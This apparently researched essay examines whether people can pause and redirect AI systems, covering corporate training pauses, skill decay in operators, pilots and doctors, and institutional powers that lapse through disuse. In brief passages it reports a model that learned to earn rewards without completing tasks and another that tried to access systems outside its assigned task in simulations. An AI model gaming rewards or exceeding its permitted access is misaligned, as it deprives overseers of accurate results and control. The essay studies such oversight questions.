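| Italian order, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks | ChatGPT in other countries |

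One company's pause may do little to slow the whole field. Suppose company A would develop a new capability on 1 March and company B would develop it on 10 March. If A pauses for two weeks, it develops the capability on 15 March, five days after B. A's pause delays the capability's arrival by nine days, and a year-long pause would delay it by the same amount.

If *d* is the length of the leading company's pause and *g* is its lead over the next company, then

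delay to the field = the smaller of *d* and *g*

A pause by a company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay the field at all. If there are only two companies and both pause for two weeks, that delays the field by the full two weeks.

This assumes that the other company carries on as before. B might speed up to win A's customers, or it might slow down because A has found a danger that they share. Something like the second happened in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of an incident in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic found the incidents that led it to pause some of its work. A pause can also be worthwhile without slowing the field, since it keeps the company's own unsafe model from doing harm. But the ability to stop itself gives a company only limited power over how fast AI advances.

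### Pledges, an accord and a letter

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The calculation helps explain this condition, since a company that pauses without a lead gives up its position without delaying the field. But if every company adopted this condition, none would have to pause when the race was closest, which may be when they are most tempted to cut corners.

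Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise, as it showed that summer. The promise mattered because it gave other people a reason to expect a pause. A rival might be more willing to stop if it can count on Anthropic to do the same.

Rivals also need to know when a pause is happening. In mid-August, while OpenAI was publicly describing its pauses, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did not disclose the pauses in its own training and testing until the end of the month. The two companies' pauses may have overlapped, but neither company could have relied on the other's pausing.

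On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. If the companies keep to it, outsiders may learn more about what happens inside them. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives the government no new power to stop or redirect what the companies do.

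The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks governments to build the means to pace AI development. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing. The company distinguishes pacing within one firm, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between companies and governments. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism for pacing across the field. The mechanism needs to be lawful because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and verifiable because each company needs to know that the others have stopped.

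The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly called for a slowdown. In Lovett and Pettit's terms, their companies are only a potential team, because they have some common awareness of a wish to slow down but none of a strategy for doing so. Even the wish is uncertain, because an executive can safely call for a slowdown he doesn't expect to happen.

The United States government could help supply a strategy, but in September Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". His government showed in June that it could cut off access to a model, so it has that power but is unwilling to use it. No government has tried to slow training at several companies at once and check that they complied, so it is unknown whether the United States could do this.

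### Stopping and steering

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August under stricter safety and security rules. The company had changed how it trained its models, but it had not used the pause to change course and was still building more capable successors to Astra.

Stopping is arguably part of steering, since a driver often has to brake before a turn. Sometimes a company stops and then changes direction. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model it was training had learned to earn rewards without completing its tasks. The company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version and changed the tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the same habit again. Anthropic exercised control over the model because it knew how it wanted the model to behave, saw the model departing from that and corrected it.

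It is harder to tell how much OpenAI's pauses changed its models. In one of OpenAI's own simulations, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get into systems outside its assigned task in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the August pause may have contributed little. The company also had to pause again within a month of restarting its largest run.

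None of the pauses of 2026 concerned the outcomes that matter for structural misalignment, such as how many jobs AI replaces or how much of government people hand over to it. Suppose the suppliers of the hypothetical country's credit, electricity and budget systems all found security flaws and shut their systems down for two weeks. Even if they repaired the flaws perfectly, the remote districts would keep losing residents afterwards, because each system would resume operating under the same specification.

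Soares reports that American lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to build a "kill switch" that can suspend or shut down their models when risks are severe. This could make stopping the models more reliable, but people would still have to decide what to change before turning them back on. The hypothetical parliament might write a new specification that keeps at least one school open in every district, and change lending and electricity so that families have a reason to stay.

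Italy's 2023 order came closer to this than OpenAI's pauses did, because the regulator said what it wanted changed and ChatGPT returned once OpenAI had made the changes. But those changes concerned privacy and age checks in one product, which one company could fix in a month. To limit how far AI replaces workers, a government would have to set terms for many developers and for the firms that use their systems, and no single company could meet those terms on behalf of the others.

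## Whether people's skills fade without practice

The engineers who paused training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 worked with those systems every day. In the hypothetical country, ministry officials have not drawn up a school budget for twenty years, so if parliament suspended the budget system, it would depend on skills that nobody had used in that time.

People who could once have stepped in may have forgotten how to do the work, or they may remember how but not know what the system is currently doing. Their successors may never have learned, because the system was already doing the work when they arrived. An observer needs to know which of these has happened, because practice can restore a faded skill, but people who never had the skill need to be taught.

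### What automation leaves to people

When engineers automate an industrial plant, they leave the human operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the automatic controls and take over if they fail. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this leaves people the rare, difficult cases and takes away the everyday practice they need to handle them.

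An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. If the readings start to swing, he will find it hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or he has misjudged his own adjustment. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something has already gone wrong.

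Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge adds that operators learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute.

Even an operator who has forgotten nothing needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once can't do this. In the hypothetical country, an official who remembered perfectly how to draw up a school budget would still have to find out which schools had merged and which buildings needed repairs.

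People are bad at watching a system continuously, even though doing so would keep them informed. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

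Automatic controls can also hide a problem by compensating for it until they no longer can. For example, the budget system might keep the average class size normal by merging classes and busing pupils to the next town. A committee that checked only that figure would see nothing wrong until the next town's school was about to close too.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier research, and it does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. Psychologists have measured both in many other tasks.

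### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how much skill people lose after training. The loss grew from 0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) immediately after training to 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would do worse after that year than about 92% of newly trained people. People lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed.

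A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy, about 13 months on tests of speed, and about 11 months on tests that mixed the two.

These averages cover very different tasks, from juggling to surgery. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier analysis of largely the same research, found that nearly half of the gaps between training and retest were a week or shorter, so the estimates for longer gaps rest on less evidence. People also kept real-world and complex skills better than simple laboratory ones, which suggests that the averages may overstate the loss in a real job.

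Other features of the research may understate how much skills fade. People who return to a task after a long break often start badly and improve quickly. Many studies average several attempts, which makes the first one look better than it was. The first attempt matters because an engineer who takes over a failing electricity grid may not get another. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying.

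We can learn little about the education ministry from the larger review, because drawing up a budget involves hardly any physical skill. If cognitive skills fade faster, as Arthur and colleagues found, the ministry may lose more skill than these figures suggest. Evidence from people's jobs is scarcer, but it covers both physical and mental work.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots still fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had learned to fly on basic instruments. Only two said they still practised, at least sometimes, without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer.

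The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They strayed from 15% of their assigned speeds when approaching the airport area without either aid, compared with 8% when the autopilot flew. With so few pilots, this difference could easily be due to chance.

They did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the older radio equipment correctly, but the pilots lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of the navigation errors the researchers recorded.

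The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but had more trouble working out what it was. When a heading indicator failed, 15 pilots remarked on it, but only nine diagnosed the fault. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots eventually diagnosed the problem, but 15 also let the aircraft come close to a stall, in which the wings no longer provide enough lift. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

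Pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most also made the most navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But weaker navigators may have been more easily distracted to begin with.

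The experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers. The test was also harder than an ordinary flight, since the copilot had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions. In an older experiment, from 1971, Mengelkoch and two colleagues measured change over time by training pilots to proficiency, stopping them from flying for four months, and testing them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

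The physical skills in both experiments lasted better than the average in the 2025 review would suggest. The airline pilots probably kept theirs partly because they had practised for thousands of hours, while research on skill decay often tests people who have only just learned a task. Casner and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for future pilots if airlines reduce training in hand-flying. In the hypothetical country, a grid engineer who balanced supply and demand by hand for twenty years may therefore keep that skill long after she stops using it, but she could still misjudge which part of the grid was about to fail.

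### Doctors who work with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who work with such a system become worse at finding adenomas without it.

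One study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

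Something other than AI may have caused the decline, however. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The largest declines were at the two centres that had found the most adenomas before, so those centres may have just had an unusually good three months.

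The results with AI are also hard to interpret. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload could explain the lower rates both with and without AI, but so could doctors becoming less careful and AI making up for only part of the loss. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

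Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas. They still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused when it was off. Doctors might recover from a lapse of attention much faster than from a loss of knowledge.

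A Norwegian trial is consistent with this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

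| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Of the 13 doctors, six found fewer polyps at the end, five found more and two found about the same number.

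This study did not exactly repeat the Polish one, so it cannot be called a failed replication. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues think any loss of skill may be temporary. They also counted only larger polyps, so they could have missed a decline in finding small ones. For the experienced doctors, their results are compatible with a true rate after AI of about 23% to 31%, which doesn't quite rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

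*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes another study, which followed 53 doctors for three years. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving at colonoscopies done without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study, so that study is an early warning but weak support for a general claim that AI erodes medical skill.

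### Skills that nobody has learned

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Later operators would lack those skills. The change could go unnoticed for years, because the plant runs the same way whoever is watching it.

Suppose the education ministry had 40 budget officials when the AI system took over, one of each age from 25 to 64. Each year one official retires at 65 and is replaced by a 25-year-old who never learns to draw up a budget by hand.

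| Years since the system took over | Officials who ever did the work by hand | Most experience any of them had when they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 39 years |
| 10 | 30 | 29 years |
| 20 | 20 | 19 years |
| 30 | 10 | 9 years |
| 40 | 0 | None |

After twenty years, half the staff have done the work, but the people who knew it best have left. The 20 who remain would be rusty, but they could probably relearn it faster than a beginner could learn it, and they could teach the others. After forty years, new staff would have to work the method out from old files, if anybody had kept them. Parliament could still recover its capacity in both cases, but it would take much longer in the second. A ministry that wanted to preserve the skill cheaply would therefore start teaching it while some of the 20 were still there.

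Working with AI does not always keep beginners from learning. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after they stopped using it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. Those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. But the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records, so differences between the doctors themselves may explain the result.

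These results are only modestly reassuring for the ministry. The AI marks suspicious spots, but the doctor still guides the camera and examines the bowel, so a trainee practises much of the job in every examination. The Norwegian beginners had also performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. An official who joins the ministry after the budget system has taken over the whole task gets neither the early training nor the daily practice.

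### Which skills steering needs

To redirect the budget system, people would have to notice that the districts were emptying, work out why, decide what they wanted instead, and run school funding without the system for a while.

The pilots and doctors had to notice something on a screen in front of them. The pilots' skill at spotting a failed instrument is therefore weak evidence of whether officials would notice a slow decline. That depends more on whether anybody compares this year's figures with those of ten years ago.

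The evidence on diagnosis comes mostly from the pilots, whose instrument failures each had a single cause. Officials would find diagnosis harder, because three AI systems together emptied the districts.

None of these studies tests whether people lose the ability to decide what they want. A committee choosing between keeping a village school and repairing a city hospital has to weigh one group's interests against another's, and no researcher can mark its answer right or wrong. Members of parliament may stay in practice because they still make such choices on other subjects. But they may lack the detailed knowledge they need to decide well about schools, such as how small a school can get before it struggles to find teachers.

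Operating by hand has the most research behind it, but that research covers physical tasks much better than office work. It gives more direct reason to worry about the skills of people who would run the electricity grid than about the skills of those who would write the school budget.

### What refresher training can do

How often people need to practise depends on how much they can afford to lose. Tatel found that skills fade at a roughly steady rate. If people lose half of what they gained in training after *h* months, the share they still have after *t* months is

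share kept = 1 − *t* / (2*h*)

If every refresher restored the skill completely, the figures in *Procedural skill retention and decay* would be the share of the skill that people still had just before each refresher.

| Time between refreshers | Accuracy (half lost in 6.5 months) | Speed (half lost in 13 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 88% |
| 6 months | 54% | 77% |
| 12 months | 8% | 54% |

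If people practised once a year and an emergency came just before the next exercise, they would be close to where they started on tasks that demand accuracy. This is probably too pessimistic for experts, and even occasional use of a skill may slow its decline. Mengelkoch's team advised that pilots who have learned hand-eye skills well need to practise them only occasionally, but need to practise cognitive skills more often. Casner and colleagues note that pilots could legally go almost two years without flying and still fly without passengers under visual flight rules, but only six months if they wanted to fly on instruments.

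Frequent training does little good if people practise the wrong thing. Seven of the 16 airline pilots said that their regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

Bainbridge saw the same difficulty with simulators, since they can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies, partly by giving trainees unlikely faults that only the trainer knows about. For simpler skills, even a basic simulator may be enough. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift where this is safe, which would also keep them familiar with the plant's current state.

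The education ministry could do something similar by having officials draw up the budget for a different district by hand every few months. Experienced staff could work with new ones, and they would all have to find out how that district's schools were doing. Bainbridge thought the most reliable automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators would otherwise get almost no practice. The exercise could therefore be needed even if the system never made a mistake, although it would then seem least worthwhile.

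## Whether institutional powers lapse without use

Education ministry officials who practise drawing up budgets may keep the skill for decades, but parliament can use that skill only if its power to suspend the budget system is still usable. An institution's unused power can weaken because politicians stop treating it as available, the organisation loses unwritten know-how, the older way of working it would fall back on disappears, or people come to depend so heavily on a system that stopping it would be too disruptive.

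### Powers that politicians stop using

A bill becomes law in the United Kingdom only when the monarch assents to it. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse, in 1708. Her ministers advised her to block a bill to arm a militia in Scotland because French ships were heading there. No later statute removed the power to refuse, but monarchs now assent to every bill Parliament passes. They do so by convention, a rule that politicians treat as binding although courts don't enforce it. During the Brexit disputes of 2019, lawyers argued publicly about whether ministers could still advise a refusal, but no minister tried it.

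Desuetude is the lapse of a legal power through long disuse, and English law generally does not recognise it. In 1818 a man accused of murder claimed the right to settle the case by fighting his accuser, which nobody in England had done for centuries. The judges ruled that the right still existed. The accuser declined to fight, and Parliament abolished trial by battle the following year.

Canadian scholars disagree about a more recent case. Canada's constitution lets the federal government disallow, or veto, a provincial law within a year of receiving a copy. According to *Original Powers* (Dalwood, 2024), federal governments did this more than 110 times, mostly in the country's first decades. They last did so in 1943, against an Alberta statute that banned leasing land to enemy aliens or to Hutterites, a pacifist religious group.

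The constitutional scholar Richard Albert thinks this power has lapsed through disuse, which lawyers call desuetude. Dalwood explains that Albert applies three tests: politicians must have left the power unused for a long time, done so consciously, and publicly repudiated it. Long disuse leads everyone to expect that the power will stay unused, until using it becomes politically intolerable. Albert adds that the courts have taken over the power's role, since the federal government can challenge a provincial law there.

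Dalwood answers that politicians never repudiated the power in the way Albert's tests require. In 1971 the federal government offered to abolish it as part of a package of reforms, but the package failed. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau withdrew the offer ten years later, when the provinces insisted on a "notwithstanding clause" that lets legislatures override many constitutional rights. Dalwood also argues that people should be able to use a constitution's text to criticise current practice, however long politicians have neglected the text.

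The history can also be read differently, because the provinces may have seen no need to press for repeal of a power they already thought was dead. Dalwood also cites a 1938 Supreme Court ruling that the power still existed, but this doesn't settle much because governments were still using it then. In 1981 the court said that the power was still legally available but had in effect fallen into disuse.

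A judge might therefore uphold a disallowance, but a cabinet would first have to be willing to order one. The federal government could probably still use the power, but only against provincial laws so extreme that breaking the convention would seem the lesser harm. How much control Canada has lost depends on how far the courts can replace disallowance, and they cannot replace it fully. A province can invoke the notwithstanding clause to protect a law from challenge under many rights for five years at a time, and can renew that protection. Dalwood wants to revive disallowance for such cases, after Saskatchewan used the clause in 2023 to protect a law on the names and pronouns of transgender pupils.

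The notwithstanding clause had itself looked close to dead. In *The Reincarnation of the Notwithstanding Clause*, Albert placed it in a "constitutional purgatory" between illegitimacy and desuetude (lapse through disuse). In *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause*, Albert (2018) was still discussing how to revive it, and Quebec invoked it the next year.

American scholars disagree about how far practice can change a constitution. Samuel Issacharoff and Trevor Morrison argue in *Constitution by Convention* that settled practice helps give the text its meaning. Saikrishna Prakash objects in *Against Constitution by Convention* that politicians are only temporary agents of the people and should not acquire powers by taking them. If practice can add a power, it can presumably also remove one.

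The United States Congress lost a power in a different way, through a court ruling. A 1976 law let the two houses end a president's state of emergency by majority vote, without his signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down such "legislative vetoes". The president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell well short of two thirds. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as saying that "retrieving a lost power is no easy business in our constitutional order".

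Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) puts more of the blame on Congress, which had failed to use the veto effectively before the court ruled. The 1976 law also required both houses to consider every six months whether each emergency should end, and Congress ignored that duty for decades. Yet the legislative veto survives informally without a legal basis, unlike the Canadian power, which remains in law but goes unused. Agencies still ask congressional committees for approval before moving money between programmes, because the same committees will decide their next budget.

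### Know-how that nobody wrote down

An institution may no longer know how to use a power that everyone agrees it has. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied this problem in nuclear weapons design, which has unusually thorough records. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps could not, such as how to ride a bicycle. People pass it on by working together, so it can disappear if one generation of practitioners leaves before the next has learned from them.

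A later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They described computer programs that still left out major pieces of physics, so designers had to judge which results to trust. A newcomer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

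These people had a reason to stress judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the need for judgement was an argument for continuing to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore also looked at countries that had tried to copy a bomb. In 1945 a spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet team still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Part of that time went on producing plutonium in a country devastated by the war. But the team also had to repeat many of the American calculations and experiments, and struggled to cast explosives that would detonate evenly.

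MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all design stopped for about two generations, countries would have to reinvent nuclear weapons rather than copy them from old files. But they add that people would know the task was possible and roughly how hard it was, that some skills would survive in civilian industries, and that a crude bomb might be much easier to build. The first tests by other countries also mostly succeeded, so reinvention need not involve repeated failure.

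The United States later had to revive part of this know-how. It needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, but had not made any since the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, reports that the responsible agency recognised it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. Problems with the material cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year.

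The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the auditors as saying that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency denied that it had lost the knowledge but acknowledged that retirements had made its task harder. It eventually produced material that it considered at least as good as the original. The auditors also blamed poor management, including an unrealistic construction schedule and a pilot plant that the agency did not use as planned. Forgetting the process left the agency more vulnerable to these other mistakes.

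Even when a lost capacity can be recovered, rebuilding it can take far longer than experts expect. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the American atomic bomb laboratory, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had taken for granted.

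A government can also lose know-how on purpose. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of what makes disarmament hard to reverse. A government could give up any capacity that depends on such knowledge without repealing a law, by not replacing the people who have it.

### Falling back on paper

Organisations that replace an old way of working often assume they could return to it in an emergency. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, had to go back to older methods in March 2019, when ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) disabled 500 of its servers and 2,700 computers. The company refused to pay and shut down its whole network.

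BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how Norsk Hydro kept operating after an attack. At its worst-hit plant, in Pennsylvania, technicians no longer knew what customers had ordered or which of more than 50,000 metal dies to use. The plant manager set up old computers from a storeroom to print orders, which sales staff carried to the machines. He also took a fax machine out of a closet so that suppliers could send their payment details. Pensioners who lived near a plant in Norway came in to print and sort orders. Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* adds that returning retirees knew the old paper system, and that the company had an emergency organisation at every level from head office to individual plants.

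Microsoft had helped with the recovery and had an interest in presenting it as a success. The fallback was costly and incomplete. Three weeks later the company had only four working computers in the United States, and estimates of the total cost range from $60 million to $71 million. Several plants had to shut, but many kept producing.

Ascension, a chain of about 140 American hospitals, had more trouble working on paper after a ransomware attack in May 2024. Some of its hospitals turned ambulances away, and the chain took more than a month to restore electronic records everywhere. Ascension said its staff had trained for such disruptions, but nurses and doctors told reporters about delayed or lost test results and medication errors.

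The two organisations do different work, so this comparison cannot show that one had prepared better. A patient may need a test result within the hour, but a customer can wait a week for window frames. Hydro paid its Brazilian workers by copying the previous month's payroll, which its chief information officer judged about 90% accurate. That level of accuracy is tolerable for wages but would be disastrous for drug doses. Hospital computers can also warn doctors about allergies or dangerous drug combinations, which paper charts don't do.

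Much of what saved Hydro was also left over from earlier decades, and nobody had kept it for that purpose. The Pennsylvania plant dates from the Second World War, so its work once ran without computers. The fax machine will eventually break, and one day no living pensioner will remember the paper system. A factory that used software from the day it opened would have had no old method to return to. To judge whether an organisation could work without its AI system, an observer should therefore ask whether it ever has, and how much of the old equipment and how many of the old staff are left.

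### When stopping costs too much

A power can also stay legal, well understood and technically possible while becoming too expensive to use. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

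In the hypothetical country, suppose that suspending the budget system for a term would have cost 10 million in its first year. The cost grows by 15% a year, as schools stop employing people to manage their accounts and suppliers connect their billing to the system. If *c* is the cost at the start and *g* is its yearly growth, then

cost after *t* years = *c* (1 + *g*)ᵗ

After twenty years, a suspension costs about 164 million. Parliament would reasonably act only to prevent a harm greater than the cost, so the smallest harm worth acting against is now sixteen times what it was. Parliament can sensibly use the statute against fewer and fewer problems, even though nobody has weakened it. If the supplier knows this, it can close many more schools before it needs to fear a suspension.

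Dependence does not always make change impossible, however. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours on the mainland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters opposed switching. The number of cars roughly tripled over the following decade, and every new junction and bus made a switch more expensive. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch anyway, and four years later the whole country changed sides on a Sunday morning in September.

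The change cost Sweden more than it would have in the 1930s, but the country could still make it. Sweden had four years to prepare, and drivers could see exactly what to do. A parliament that has to suspend an AI system during a crisis may have neither advantage. Dependence is therefore more likely to keep a parliament from acting quickly than to keep it from acting at all.

### Powers that still worked after decades

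Some unused powers work the first time a government needs them. Canada's Emergencies Act became law in 1988, and no government used it for 34 years. The federal government declared an emergency under the Act in February 2022, after protesters against pandemic rules had blocked central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks. Banks froze some participants' accounts, police cleared the streets, and the government revoked the declaration after nine days.

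Courts later criticised the government's use of the Act but did not suggest that the power had lapsed. In 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable, because the situation did not meet the Act's definition of a national emergency, and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026. A public inquiry had concluded in 2023 that the situation did meet the definition, though its commissioner said he reached that view reluctantly. The episode shows that ministers, banks and police could carry out a plan that none of them had used before. It also shows that a government with no experience of a power may misjudge when the law allows it.

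A similar power in Britain did survive a court challenge. Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 lets a UK minister stop a Scottish bill from going for royal assent if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that it would harm how the law works on matters reserved to the UK Parliament. No minister used the power until January 2023, when the UK government blocked a bill to make it easier for people to change their legal gender. That December, a judge in Scotland's Court of Session ruled that the order was lawful and described section 35 as part of the constitutional framework of devolution. The Scottish government did not appeal.

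Frequent use can weaken a power more than neglect does. Canada's early governments disallowed so many provincial laws that in 1887 a conference of provincial premiers called for the federal government to lose the power. Resentment at overuse may have helped to end it. Even a single attempt to use a power can end it. In 2008 the Grand Duke of Luxembourg said that his conscience would not allow him to approve a law on euthanasia, and parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval. His power was finkish, meaning that trying to use it caused it to disappear.

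For such powers, twenty years of silence may be a sign of good management, although silence alone cannot show that the power still works.

### What keeps a power usable

| Power | Years without use | Written conditions for using it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing royal assent | 318 so far | None | Convention rules it out |
| Disallowing Canadian provincial laws | 83 so far | A one-year deadline | Most scholars consider it obsolete |
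| Canada's Emergencies Act | 34 | A national emergency, as the Act defines it | Used in 2022, but two courts found that the conditions were not met |
| Section 35 of the Scotland Act | 24 | Harm to the law on matters reserved to the UK Parliament | Used in 2023, and a court upheld it |

All four powers exist in law, so a legal basis cannot explain why only some of them lapsed. Written conditions for using a power may matter more. They give a government a public reason for acting and give courts a way to judge the result, so using the power looks less like a break with custom. The powers that lapsed left almost everything to their holders' discretion.

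Public expectation also seems to matter. Most people expect an elected government to act in an emergency, but hardly anyone expects a king to overrule Parliament. Expectations can change after a power is created, as they did in Canada when people began to look to the courts to protect their rights.

Four cases are too few to show which of these explanations is right, especially since the powers that lapsed have also gone unused for much longer than the others. The Emergencies Act might also look obsolete if no government needed it again until 2070.

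A power is probably less likely to lapse if somebody's job includes looking for occasions to use it. After the Scottish Parliament passes a bill, the UK government's law officers have four weeks to decide whether to refer it to the Supreme Court, so government lawyers had reason to read every Scottish bill closely even in the years when nobody used section 35. The American nuclear laboratories have a stronger arrangement, since a 1993 law required a programme to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests. Even so, the agency in charge struggled to remake Fogbank. A body with a duty to preserve a capacity can still overlook one part of it, or may not perform the duty at all, as when Congress neglected its six-monthly reviews.

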